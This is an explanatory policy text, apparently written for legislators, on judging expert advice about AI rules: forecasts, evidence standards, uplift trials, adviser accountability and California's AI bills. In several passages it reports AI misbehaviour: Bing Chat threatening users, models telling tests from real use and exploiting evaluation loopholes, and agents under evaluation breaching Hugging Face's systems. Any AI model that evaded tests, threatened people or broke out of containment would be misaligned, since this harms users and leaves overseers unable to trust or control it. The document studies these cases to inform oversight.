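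Superforecasters gave lower odds of extinction from AI, and they also underestimated AI progress. The second fact is weaker evidence than it seems that their extinction odds are too low. All four AI results came from the same burst of progress in language models, so they are closer to one surprise than to four. Someone can also be wrong about how fast AI improves and still be right that people would control it.

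Nearer-term forecasts can also inform estimates of the chance of disaster. Suppose an expert has said that rapid progress would raise her estimate from 2% to 10%. If progress is then rapid, a legislator can check whether she has raised it to 10%. This tests whether she is consistent, but not whether 10% is right.

### The testing recommendation's forecast in checkable form

In the earlier example, an AI model raised novices' success rate from 35% with a search engine alone to 40%, an uplift of 5 percentage points. The hypothetical adviser could make their forecast checkable by building on that study.

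| Element | Original forecast | Checkable version (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Uplift will grow | In a repeat of the study with 200 novices in each group, the best publicly available model raises the success rate by at least 15 points over search alone |
| Date | Within two years | By 31 December 2028 |
| Probability | None | 70% |
| Judge | None | An evaluator that the legislature picks at random from a qualified list, using grading rules fixed in advance |

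The 15-point threshold makes the forecast unlikely to come true by chance. If true uplift had not changed, a study with 200 novices in each group would find a result of 15 points or more only about 2% of the time. With a threshold of 5 points, the forecast would come true about half the time just because of which novices took part.

The adviser should also say whether the novices will use the model with its ordinary safeguards on, because better safeguards could hide growth in the model's capabilities. A separate forecast for the model without safeguards would estimate how much it might help someone who steals it or is skilled enough to get around them.

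Someone also has to carry out the repeat study, or nobody can check whether the adviser's forecast was right. The legislature should therefore set aside money for the study when it commissions the advice, rather than let the adviser or a developer decide later whether to do it.

None of this helps a committee that has to vote this spring. The committee could also ask for a shorter-term forecast, such as the probability that the best score on DualChem, now about 67%, will pass 80% by the end of March. That would give some indication of how well the adviser understands the pace of progress, but DualChem doesn't measure how much AI helps novices. The committee would learn more by asking the adviser to predict the results of uplift studies that evaluators have finished but not yet published.

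## How much evidence a recommendation needs

A committee that votes this spring can't wait for the next uplift study, so it has to decide whether its current evidence is enough. Some researchers want strong evidence of danger before a government restricts AI developers. Others think this demand favours doing nothing, because developers hold much of the evidence and choose how much to share.

### The call for evidence and the reply

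*A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, the 2024 statement whose undisclosed company ties were discussed earlier, argues that a risk should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal" rules. It also calls for studies of marginal risk, the danger AI adds to what people could already do without it, and for a plan that matches possible rules to future conditions. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in a 2025 Science article, *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, that policy should both draw on evidence and help produce it.

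Casper and colleagues agree that governments need evidence, but they object to delaying every rule until it exists. They argue that the published evidence is a biased sample of what a legislature would want to know, partly because developers choose what to publish. For example, in February 2023 Microsoft announced Bing Chat, an AI assistant that threatened some of its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on the decisions that led to it.

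Companies may also avoid creating evidence. Casper and colleagues quote legal guidance that warns engineers about describing a product's dangers in emails, because an opposing lawyer could use them in court. A government that waits for such evidence may never get it, because nobody wrote it down. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes the related problem that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share.

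Some disasters also follow a long run of good results. Casper and colleagues give the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine times before the launch that destroyed it in 1986. This is a good argument against relying on a clean record, but not against high standards of evidence, because the managers had evidence of the danger and gave it too little weight. Seals on the boosters had come back damaged from earlier shuttle flights, and engineers had warned the managers about the seals the night before the launch. A legislator should therefore ask about near misses as well as disasters.

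The comparison with tobacco is weaker. Casper and colleagues quote three calls for more evidence, about tobacco in 1965, climate change in 1990 and a Californian AI bill in 2024, and invite readers to guess who made them. The similar wording is a reminder that a demand for proof can be a delaying tactic. It doesn't show that people who ask for more evidence about AI are delaying, since people also ask for more when the evidence is weak.

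### How far the two sides disagree

The two sides agree more than they appear to. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI systems, from process rules, which limit how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. They accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because a government that understands little has more need of the information those rules produce.

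They list 15 process measures, including model registers, independent risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine and the United States one.

The rules that the 2024 statement calls highly committal are probably mostly substantive, so both sides would let a legislature wait for better evidence before banning anything. The statement also supports a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, but Casper and colleagues complain that it gives regulators no particular role in them.

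Bommasani and Stephen Casper have since both been members of the writing group for the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. In it, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it leaves readers to judge which mistake would be worse.

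California's governor, Gavin Newsom, commissioned another attempt to resolve the problem in September 2024, the month he vetoed a frontier AI bill. Five of the people who wrote the 2024 statement contributed to it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) accepts many kinds of evidence besides observed harms, including predictions, simulations, comparisons with earlier technologies, and adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It points out that medicine can give priority to randomised trials because its scientific foundations are stronger than AI's.

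Bommasani and colleagues summarise their approach as "trust but verify". They suggest governments draw on companies' expertise but also require disclosure, protect whistleblowers and outside evaluators, and collect reports of harm after release. Several of these measures are also on the list of 15.

A broad definition of evidence lets a legislature consider dangers that have not yet hurt anyone, but it also allows weaker evidence. A simulation's results depend on assumptions its designers choose, and an adviser can make AI look dangerous by comparing it with tobacco, or safe by comparing it with a harmless invention that once frightened people. A legislature that accepts such evidence has to be more careful about how much weight to give each piece.

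The sides could still disagree about the testing recommendation, because the hypothetical adviser hasn't said what should happen to a model that does badly on the test. If the law only requires an independent test and a published report, it is close to the process rules that both sides might accept on modest evidence. If the law also blocks the release of a model that does badly, it becomes a substantive rule and needs a stronger case. A legislator should ask which version the adviser means before asking whether the evidence is enough.

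### The evidence needed for reporting, testing and a ban

How much evidence a rule needs depends on its cost and how much harm it could prevent. Under the threshold formula given earlier, a rule is justified if the probability of danger exceeds the rule's cost divided by the harm it would prevent. The invented figures below assume the danger, if real, would cause 1,000 units of harm.

| Rule | Cost | Harm prevented if the danger is real | Probability needed |
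|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to report incidents | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Duty to test before release | 20 | 500 | 4% |
| Ban on release | 400 | 900 | 44% |

The last column compares each rule only with doing nothing. At a probability of 50%, the expected loss is 450 units with the ban, 500 with inaction and only 270 with testing. The ban would beat testing only if the probability were above 95%, because it costs 380 units more and prevents at most 400 more. An adviser who recommends a ban therefore has to show both that the danger is likely and that a cheaper rule would not be enough.

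Ana and Ben both accept a probability of 5%, which gives expected losses of 50 units with no rule, 46 with reporting and 45 with testing. The losses with reporting and testing are so close that a small change in any of the invented figures could reverse their order. Reporting might then be the better first step, since the incident reports could justify raising or lowering the 5% estimate before the legislature decides about testing.

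The table also leaves out how easily a legislature can reverse each choice. The legislature can repeal a reporting duty after two years and lose little, but after a long ban, researchers may have left and companies may have moved. A ban that expires after six months unless the legislature renews it would do less harm if it proved needless, so it requires less evidence than a permanent one.

Inaction can also have irreversible effects. The United Nations panel notes that nobody can withdraw access to an open model after its release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can still switch it off. The case for testing before release is therefore stronger for open models, even if the evidence of danger is the same.

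### Evidence for advice against rules

The findings and forecasts in advice against a rule need evidence, just as claims about danger do. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote to Newsom about the Californian bill. In the passage that Casper and colleagues quote, they criticised its "misplaced emphasis on hypothetical risks" but also warned that it "could have unintended consequences" for American competitiveness. The warning may have been right, but it was also a prediction about something that had not happened. A legislator who asks for evidence of the danger should also ask for evidence of the economic damage.

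Opponents of the testing recommendation might say that tests would delay useful models or drive developers abroad. A committee could ask how long comparable tests have taken, and whether any developer has left a jurisdiction because of a similar requirement. If opponents say that developers' own tests are good enough, the committee could ask how often outside evaluators have found something that the developer missed.

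Supporters of process rules can also dismiss the burden of those rules too quickly. Casper and colleagues call the risk of needless paperwork from registering models "practically negligible" without measuring it. They are probably right about a short registration form, but an independent biological test takes weeks of work by scarce specialists.

Supporters also need evidence that their rule would work. The United Nations panel found more than 40 types of governance instruments for AI and concluded that they rarely measure real-world effectiveness. Evidence of a danger doesn't show that a test would catch it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous model could pass a compulsory test.

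### Tracing a finding to its source

A finding often reaches a legislator as a summary of a summary, and each one leaves out details. Staff can recover them by tracing the citations back to the people who ran the test and asking five questions.

| Question | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Who ran the test? | The only source is the model's own developer |
| On which model version? | The adviser says "current models" and gives no names or dates |
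| What did they withhold? | The settings, the raw data or the unsuccessful attempts are missing |
| Has anyone repeated it? | Several documents cite the same single test |
| How far does it generalise? | A claim about all models or people rests on one company, task or group |

The UN panel's preliminary report is useful for practice because readers can use its references to check Tucker and colleagues' objection that it relied on evidence from developers and groups close to them. The objection holds for several of the report's claims about what AI can do, but the sources behind those claims differ.

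The United Nations panel says that AI developers are reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code. It cites only a blog post by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The panel has turned one company's statement about itself into a claim about developers in general. Readers would also need to know what Google counts as generated code, since engineers may rewrite much of it.

The panel's claim that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete doubles every four to seven months comes from METR, which is not a developer but depends on developers for access. The trend is based on software tasks, so it provides little evidence about laboratory work.

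The panel took its benchmark figures from Scale AI and Epoch AI. In Scale AI's results, the best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. In Epoch AI's results, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. Neither organisation is a frontier developer, but Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in 2025 and OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath. The panel could have mentioned these ties, though they don't make the scores wrong.

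Tucker and colleagues are therefore mostly right about the evidence on capabilities, although only the claim about code comes directly from a developer. Other parts of the report use sources that are more independent of developers. On jobs, for example, the panel cites academic research that found a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among young Americans in AI-exposed occupations, and Danish data that showed almost no effect.

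Evidence from an interested party can still be strong if others can confirm it. The panel reports that after Mozilla began using advanced AI models, it fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser in April 2026, compared with about 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Anthropic made one of those models, so it benefits from this result being reported. But Mozilla's engineers could check whether each bug was real before fixing it.

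A legislator could reasonably have high confidence in the evidence about the Firefox bugs, less in METR's trend, and least in the figure for the share of code. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to use calibrated language to show how strong the evidence is. Each legislature would then not have to judge that again for itself.

Staff should also count the underlying studies rather than the reports that cite them. The UN panel's report repeatedly cites the International AI Safety Report. If both cite the same METR study, the legislator still has only one study. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, went too far when he said in the United Nations announcement that the panel's findings on AI's uneven benefits were "independently verified". The panel's job is to assess and document evidence, not to repeat the studies.

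### What an incident shows and what might follow

A single incident can prove that something is possible, but it can't show how often it will happen. In September 2026 the UN panel published a brief about AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breaching Hugging Face's systems. According to the United Nations press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel separated what the incident shows from what might happen with more capable agents. The table sorts three of the panel's claims this way.

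| Claim | Kind of claim | What to ask |
|---|---|---|
| A misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it came together in a real system | Finding about the incident | Which records support this, and have outsiders seen them? |
| Current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own | Explanation that also needs other research | Have other researchers found the same behaviour in other models? |
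| Agents may come to understand safeguards and plan around them | Possible future | What would people observe first if this were happening? |

The panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer count on being able to steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. In its brief, the panel does not predict a severe case, but it also doesn't treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. An adviser who quoted only half of that position could make the panel sound relaxed or alarmed.

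The United Nations press release is less careful when it says that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". One breach can't support such a broad claim, even alongside other research. The release first offers a simpler explanation, that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. If that was the main cause, a legislature could require those practices now, but if the main cause was how developers train agents, ordinary security rules would not be enough.

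The agents were under evaluation when they broke in, so a law that requires more tests should also require evaluators to contain the models they test. The incident provides no evidence about biological uplift.

### What the novice trial establishes

The testing recommendation rests on the finding that current models give novices some uplift, and the United Nations panel's report is little help in checking that finding. In its list of evidence gaps, the panel writes that studies show AI lowering the expertise needed to develop and use bioengineered agents, but it cites none of them there. It adds that the extent of the risk remains poorly understood.

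Hong and colleagues published a more direct test in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to do laboratory work either with AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core laboratory sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%).

Nine successes are too few to measure a modest difference. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in completion rates runs from about 10 percentage points in favour of the internet group to about 7 points in favour of the AI group. These models therefore probably did not raise the completion rate from 6.6% to 20%, but they could have doubled it. A trial of this size would detect a true doubling only about a quarter of the time, and researchers would need about 320 people in each group to detect one 80% of the time.

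A later statistical model used the results of the separate tasks, so it could include data from people who did not finish the sequence. It estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. A value of 1 would mean no effect, so the data are compatible with AI lowering the success rate somewhat, leaving it unchanged or raising it a lot. An analysis added later also deserves less weight than the main comparison, because researchers could have chosen it after seeing the data.

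Two advisers could cite this trial for opposite claims, one that AI raised novices' success by 40% and the other that novices did worse with AI. Both would be quoting real estimates without telling the legislature how uncertain those estimates are.

A 40% relative gain on each task could produce a much larger gain over a whole sequence. Suppose novices have a 40% chance of success at each of three independent steps, so 6.4% complete all three. If AI raised each chance to 56%, then 17.6% would complete all three. The trial showed no sign of such a jump. Real steps are not independent, though, because someone with steady hands will probably do well at several of them.

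A legislature can't learn from the trial how much the models of late 2026 would help. Benchmark scores have risen sharply since mid-2025, but they don't measure work at a laboratory bench. The effect of newer models depends partly on why about 19 in 20 participants in each group failed to finish. Better answers may change little if participants lacked practical skill, but newer models could help much more if the AI group failed because the models gave poor advice. Repeating the trial with current models would be the best way to find out.

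The participants may also differ from the people a legislature worries about, who could have more time, more money or a skilled partner. The committee should ask whether the models had their usual safeguards on.

Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. This doesn't conflict with the trial, which could not rule out such help either. An adviser should not tell a legislature that a test found such help when the test was only unable to rule it out.

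The hypothetical adviser should therefore rewrite the finding to say that one randomised trial found no clear benefit from mid-2025 models but was too small to rule out a doubling of the completion rate. The evidence doesn't support the current wording, "Current models give novices some uplift", and it wouldn't support "AI gives novices no uplift" either.

This finding is much too weak to justify a ban. It could support a reporting duty, or a testing duty that requires developers to publish the results, because these can be justified even when the probability of danger is low, and they would produce some of the missing evidence. But the adviser still has to explain why that probability is 5% and not 0.5%, because at 0.5% even the reporting duty in the earlier table would cost more than it was expected to save.

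## Whether advisers should answer for what follows from their advice

An adviser can correct a finding before a vote, but many errors become apparent only after a legislature has acted on them. The legislature then has to decide whether the adviser should bear any responsibility for the consequences. There are four main ways to hold an adviser to account.

| Form | What happens | Best suited to | Main drawback |
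|---|---|---|---|
| Legal liability | A court punishes the adviser or orders compensation | Lying, or hiding results | Good experts may refuse to advise |
| Professional consequences | The adviser loses a post, a contract or accreditation | Repeated carelessness | Officials can use them to punish unwelcome advice |
| Public explanation | The adviser tells the legislature in public what went wrong and why | Honest mistakes | It can expose advisers to abuse |
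| Later review | Someone independent works out who knew what and who did what | Failures that involve many people | It can take years |

### The case for making advisers bear some of the cost

People who shape a rule but don't bear its consequences have less reason to check their work. The owner of an unsafe bridge can sue the engineer who approved it, and a licensing board can stop that engineer from practising. An adviser who wrongly tells a legislature that a model gives novices no added ability to cause harm could do more damage, but usually risks only embarrassment.

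Legislators depend on advisers more than most clients depend on experts. If legislators cannot tell that an uplift study used the wrong baseline, it seems unfair to hold only them responsible for relying on it.

Advisers could be held liable for errors without being punished for bad luck. When a patient dies, courts usually hold the surgeon liable only if the surgeon failed to take reasonable care, and they could apply the same test to advisers. But they would need an accepted standard of care, and evaluators have not yet agreed on how to measure uplift. A court would have to choose between experts who disagree about what a careful evaluator does.

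### The case for leaving responsibility with those who decide

The legislature decides which rules to adopt, and voters can remove its members. Legislators can ask for a second opinion, pay for a repeat test or reject the advice. If advisers take the blame when things go wrong, politicians can present their own choices as scientifically necessary.

Liability could also make the advice worse. Advisers who fear punishment for a missed danger will recommend precautions that their own declared weights don't support, as Ben might in the earlier example. Others will decline to serve. An unpaid panel member who faces a 1% chance of a lawsuit costing $500,000 has an expected loss of $5,000. The British government reduces this problem by generally covering members of public bodies against civil claims, provided they acted honestly, in good faith and without recklessness.

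The two positions are compatible, because advisers can answer for the honesty and care behind their findings and forecasts while legislators answer for the value judgment they accept and the law they pass. An adviser who recommends a particular law should also have to explain publicly what went wrong if the law fails.

### The L'Aquila trial

On 6 April 2009 an earthquake killed 309 people in and around L'Aquila, in central Italy. Small tremors had shaken the area for months. Six days before the earthquake, members of Italy's Major Risks Commission, which advises the Civil Protection Department, met in the city to assess the tremors. Shortly before the meeting, the department's deputy head, Bernardo De Bernardinis, told a television reporter that scientists saw no danger because the tremors were releasing energy, reasoning that seismologists reject.

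Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six experts with manslaughter. In October 2012 Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison. In his written judgment, published in January 2013, Billi explained that he convicted them for assessing the risk superficially and for reassuring the public. Relatives had testified that some victims, who used to leave their homes after a tremor, stayed indoors on the night of the earthquake because of the reassurance. Billi accepted that nobody could have predicted the earthquake, and he rejected the claim in news reports around the world that Italy had jailed scientists for failing to predict it.

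An appeal court acquitted the six experts in November 2014. It judged their statements by the science of the time and did not hold them responsible for De Bernardinis's interview. It upheld his conviction for some of the deaths and cut his sentence to two years, suspended. Italy's highest court confirmed both decisions in November 2015. The only conviction that stood was for communication, by an official who had spoken for the scientists before they met.

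Something similar could easily happen with AI. An evaluator might report that a small study found no clear uplift, and a minister might then announce that the model is safe. Evaluators should publish their own wording at the same time as the government's and correct misstatements quickly.

Criminal law is harder to apply to advice on AI. In L'Aquila, residents heard the reassurance and decided within days whether to sleep indoors. A legislature, a regulator, a developer and an attacker would all make choices between advice on AI rules and any deaths, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that an adviser's words had caused the deaths.

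### The BSE Inquiry

British vets identified BSE, or "mad cow" disease, in 1986. A working party led by the zoologist Richard Southwood reported in February 1989 that the risk to people appeared remote, but that the implications would be extremely serious if this assessment was wrong. In March 1996 the government announced that the disease had probably spread to people. Its human form has killed 178 people in the UK.

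Lord Phillips's inquiry published its report in October 2000. Its terms of reference required it to take account of the state of knowledge at the time, so it could not criticise people merely for failing to foresee what scientists later discovered. In the first volume, *Findings and Conclusions*, it found that the government had not lied about BSE. Ministers and officials had believed the risk was remote, and were so anxious to prevent panic that they ran a campaign of reassurance, which the inquiry called a mistake. They had also treated the working party's provisional opinion as established fact.

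The advice also had a flaw. The working party wanted to keep certain cattle organs out of baby food but proposed no such protection for adults who might eat organs from infected animals that did not yet look ill. However, most of the inquiry's criticism concerned how the government had communicated and used the advice. *Findings and Conclusions* also recommended that departments keep enough expertise to review committees' advice. Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct* counted nearly 30 senior civil servants and eight former ministers among those the inquiry named, after a decade in which the public had largely blamed scientists.

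The most useful lesson for AI is that advice goes out of date. In 1990, vets found that a pet cat had died of a disease similar to BSE. This weakened the assumption that BSE would behave like scrapie, a sheep disease that had never been known to infect people. Yet officials went on citing the working party's 1989 report. Findings about AI models go out of date much faster, so advisers should put an expiry date on them. The hypothetical adviser could say that nobody should rely on the trial of mid-2025 models after 2027 unless someone has repeated it with newer ones.

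A later review is also useless if nobody reads it. Malcolm Ferguson-Smith, one of the inquiry's three members, complained in 2001 that officials handling a foot and mouth disease epidemic had overlooked its recommendations. Just Food reported that he feared the 16-volume, 3,200-page report would become a "£26m doorstop".

### The UK Covid-19 Inquiry

The UK's Covid-19 inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, examined the advice governments received, how it was communicated and how it was used. It concluded that the response of the UK's four governments was often "too little, too late" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations*, 2025). Hallett also accepted that there was often no right answer or good outcome.

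The BBC reported that key scientific advisers admitted underestimating how fast Covid was spreading and overestimating their ability to control it. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, said they had been "wrong" to think that measures short of a lockdown could produce a manageable wave of infections. Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson, who have often criticised the pandemic response, think the inquiry let the advisers off too lightly. In *Covid Inquiry Module 2 report published* (2025), they object that the inquiry did not ask why advisers failed to challenge assumptions that later proved false. An inquiry meant to prevent the next mistake should ask that question, even if it is not meant to punish anyone.

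The way ministers asked for advice also weakened it. East Devon Watch's *Covid Inquiry* (2025), a blog account of the findings, reports that the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) received little information about the government's overall objectives. SAGE also recruited through existing professional networks, with no systematic process to ensure a wide enough range of expertise.

Ministers nevertheless kept saying that they were "following the science", which made it harder to see which choices were theirs. Scientists had little to do with some of those choices. The inquiry found that a scheme to subsidise restaurant meals in August 2020 was "devised in the absence of any scientific advice", as the BBC reported, so nobody could fairly blame SAGE for its effects.

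Economic advice had a different weakness. In September 2020 a briefing paper urged the Chancellor, who ran the Treasury, to "push back strongly" against a short "circuit breaker" lockdown. Hallett (2025), in *Core decision-making and political governance*, found that the paper called such a lockdown "catastrophic" but did not analyse what would happen to the economy without one. Advisers on AI could easily make the same mistake, so anyone who estimates the cost of compulsory tests should also estimate the losses likely without them.

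Missing records also make it hard to assign responsibility. Wales's chief medical officer, Frank Atherton, answered many requests for advice by email and telephone, but his office kept no full list of them, and he lacked the staff to take thorough notes at early meetings. In Northern Ireland, nobody had written down at the start of the pandemic what role the health department's chief scientific adviser would have in it. An adviser on AI rules should keep a dated copy of every question and answer, because officials and advisers may later remember them differently.

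The inquiry did not propose fines or prosecutions for scientists. Serving had already been hard on many of them, for reasons that had little to do with how good their advice was. Hallett reports that most SAGE participants received no pay for the substantial time they gave. Two men assaulted Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, in a London park, and he needed police protection for nine months. Devi Sridhar, who advised the Scottish government without pay and received death threats, told the inquiry she did not know whether she would serve on such a group again.

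Publishing scientists' advice seems to have increased the abuse they received. The former head of the office that runs SAGE told the inquiry that abuse rose after the government published the advice and minutes, according to openDemocracy's *Publishing SAGE advice led to abuse of scientists, Covid inquiry told*. That is a serious harm, but secrecy would have left outsiders unable to check the advice. Hallett recommended publishing advice as early as possible and giving advisers clear roles, support, security advice, and pay when the work takes them away from their jobs.

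The UK Government (2026) promised in March to review advisers' terms by 2027. It also said it would try to publish SAGE's papers as soon as practicable, but kept the right to withhold advice that might cause harm. Because its commitments are tracked publicly, this inquiry has a better chance of being used than the BSE report had. AI panels could adopt the same protections now, before an emergency draws public attention to their members.

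### Why outcomes are hard to attribute

Governments often follow only part of the advice they receive. On 21 September 2020 SAGE listed a circuit breaker among several measures for ministers to consider urgently. The government told people to work from home if they could and made pubs close at 10pm, but it did not impose a circuit breaker. England's second lockdown began on 5 November. The deaths that autumn are weak evidence of how well SAGE's full list would have worked, because the government never tried it.

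Even a careful estimate of what would have happened otherwise may not show who was responsible. Garden Court North Chambers' *Covid-19 Inquiry’s Module 2 Report finds “inexcusable” mistakes* (2025) attributes about 23,000 avoidable deaths in the first wave to mistakes and delay. The number comes from a model of what would have happened in England if the first lockdown had started a week earlier, on 16 March 2020, and it depends on assumptions about how people would have behaved. It can't show how much of that week was lost because scientists underestimated the virus and how much because ministers hesitated.

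When a precaution works, the attacks that would have shown it was needed don't happen, so a reviewer has to look at the test results as well as the number of attacks.

New reporting duties can make a successful law look like a failure. Suppose AI systems cause 20 incidents a year in a state and companies report a fifth of them, or 4. A new law then halves the number of incidents to 10 but raises the share reported to 70%. The state now records 7 incidents a year, 75% more than before, even though half as many occur.

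### An invented comparison of two states

A reviewer might try to solve these problems by comparing a state that has a law with one that does not, such as a hypothetical state that passes an audit law and a neighbour that does nothing.

| | Reported incidents before | Reported incidents after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the audit law | 4 | 7 | +3 |
| State without it | 4 | 10 | +6 |

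If the first state would have followed the same path as its neighbour without the law, it would have had 10 incidents, so the law would have prevented three. This calculation also assumes that companies report the same share of incidents in both states, and that the law has no effect in the neighbouring state.

The last assumption fails if developers sell the same models in both states. When an audit exposes a flaw, the developer will probably correct it everywhere. Suppose that each state would have had 12 incidents without the law. Corrections to the shared models prevent two in each state, and local rules on how companies use the models prevent three more in the state that passed the law. That state then has 7 incidents and its neighbour has 10, as in the table. Someone comparing the two states would conclude that the law prevented three incidents, but it prevented seven, five in the state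 that passed it and two in the neighbour.

If the law's only effect were to correct the models, both states would have the same number of incidents, and comparing them would show no benefit however many incidents the law had prevented. The three-incident gap in the table has to come from something local, such as how people use the models or how willing companies are to report, because both states use the safer models.

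Comparing models would be better than comparing states. If a regulator could not audit every model at once, it could choose at random which ones to audit first, then compare the flaws that users find in audited and unaudited models over the next six months. Even this would understate the benefit of audits if developers applied what they learned from one audit to their other models.

### Predictions about California's two bills

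California provides a limited test of advisers' predictions. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety protocols, be able to shut the models down, and, from 2026, hire outside auditors. Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers but does not require outside audits.

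The table takes six predictions from the public debate. The companies among these advisers all had money at stake.

| Prediction | Who made it | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California | OpenAI, August 2024 | Untested |
| SB 1047 would stifle open-source work and hamper academic research | Fei-Fei Li, computer scientist, August 2024 | Untested |
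| SB 1047's benefits would probably outweigh its costs | Anthropic, August 2024 | Untested |
| SB 53 would keep developers from cutting back on disclosure in order to compete | Anthropic, September 2025 | Partly testable |
| SB 53 risked squeezing out startups and entrenching the largest companies | Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm, September 2025 | No clear test yet |
| State laws would leave companies with a patchwork of different rules | Andreessen Horowitz, September 2025 | Partly borne out |

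Nobody can score the first three, because the bill never took effect. The growth of California's AI industry after the veto doesn't show that SB 1047 would have stopped it. The industry's growth under SB 53 doesn't prove OpenAI wrong either, because SB 53 is a much lighter law. Newsom made one claim in his veto message that didn't depend on the bill, which was that smaller, specialised models "may emerge" as equally dangerous. That claim can hardly turn out false, because he gave no date and said only that it may happen.

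Anthropic's prediction about SB 53 has been partly tested. Developers have published the frameworks that the law requires, and outsiders have begun checking developers' conduct against them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a model without safeguards that its own framework had promised. OpenAI denied breaking the law, but both sides could at least refer to a published text. However, several developers had published similar documents before the law required it, and nobody knows which of them would have stopped without it.

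The prediction about startups is weak for now, because SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The firm also didn't name a measure that anyone could later use to check the prediction, such as the number of new AI companies or their share of investment.

The patchwork of state laws has partly appeared. New York will give developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's 15 days, and Illinois will require audits that California does not. These differences may not be expensive, since a developer could meet both reporting deadlines by always reporting within 72 hours.

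Incident counts will not settle the argument soon. California's emergency services office does not have to publish its first yearly summary of critical safety incidents until 2027. Reporting was not required before 2026, so there will be no earlier figure to compare it with. The legal definition of an incident is also narrow. For instance, loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, unless the incident qualifies in some other way, so the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents might not appear in the summary.

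Li went on to co-lead the California Report, which influenced SB 53. In the report, Bommasani and colleagues wrote that they were not arguing for or against any particular bill. That made it useful to people on both sides, but it also left its contributors with little to answer for, because general principles are hard to test.

They did make one testable claim, that carefully designed policies could ease the concerns of the people most worried about generative AI. They cited a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 31% felt worried about the technology, 17% pessimistic, 27% optimistic and 11% excited. Researchers could repeat the survey, although this year's news about AI agents would affect the answers at least as much as SB 53 would.

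### A review plan for the testing recommendation

Most of these predictions are hard to judge because nobody said in advance how to judge them. An adviser can avoid this by publishing a review plan with the recommendation, setting out what the adviser expects, what to measure, who will measure it and when, and which results would count against the advice. Here is a plan for the testing recommendation.

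| Element | Entry (invented) |
|---|---|
| What the legislature adopted | Independent tests before release, with published results but no power to block a release |
| Expected benefit | A 40% chance that within two years the tests find a serious biological danger that a developer's own tests missed |
| Expected costs | A median delay of three weeks, and $2 million per model |
| Indicators | Dangers found, planted models caught, length of delays, cost, and agreement between first and repeat tests |
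| Dates | Tests begin on 1 July 2027, with an interim report a year later and a full report by 30 September 2029 |
| Independent reviewer | The legislature's audit office, helped by technical staff who took no part in the advice or the tests |
| Results that would count against the advice | The tests catch fewer than 8 of 10 planted models, the median delay exceeds six weeks, or repeat tests contradict more than one result in five |

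Under the first row, the adviser is not blamed for something the legislature left out. If a test shows that a model is dangerous and the developer releases it anyway, the test has worked. The reviewer should then ask whether the adviser had recommended a power to block releases.

The planted models let the legislature learn whether the tests work without waiting for an attack, which matters because a successful precaution leaves no visible evidence that it worked. A second team prepares ten models that it knows to be dangerous by the test's own standard, for example by training them to give expert help with the harmless stand-in tasks. It mixes them with ordinary models and doesn't tell the evaluators which are which. If the tests catch 90% of dangerous models, they will catch at least 8 of the 10 about 93% of the time. If they catch only half, they will reach 8 about 5% of the time. Tests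 that catch the planted models might still miss a danger that nobody thought to plant.

Under the plan, finding no real danger in two years of tests doesn't count against the adviser. The adviser expects 20 new models in that time, each with a 2.5% chance of a serious danger that the developer missed. Even if the adviser is right, there is a 60% chance that the tests will find none. The chance of finding nothing would fall to 5% only after about 120 such tests. The legislature should know this before it starts, or it may repeal a useful law because the tests found nothing in two years.

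Opponents of the tests should publish a plan too. If they say that developers' own tests are good enough, they could agree to have an outside team examine five released models by the end of 2028, and to count even one serious danger that a developer missed as evidence against their advice. If they expect companies to leave, they should say how many and by when.

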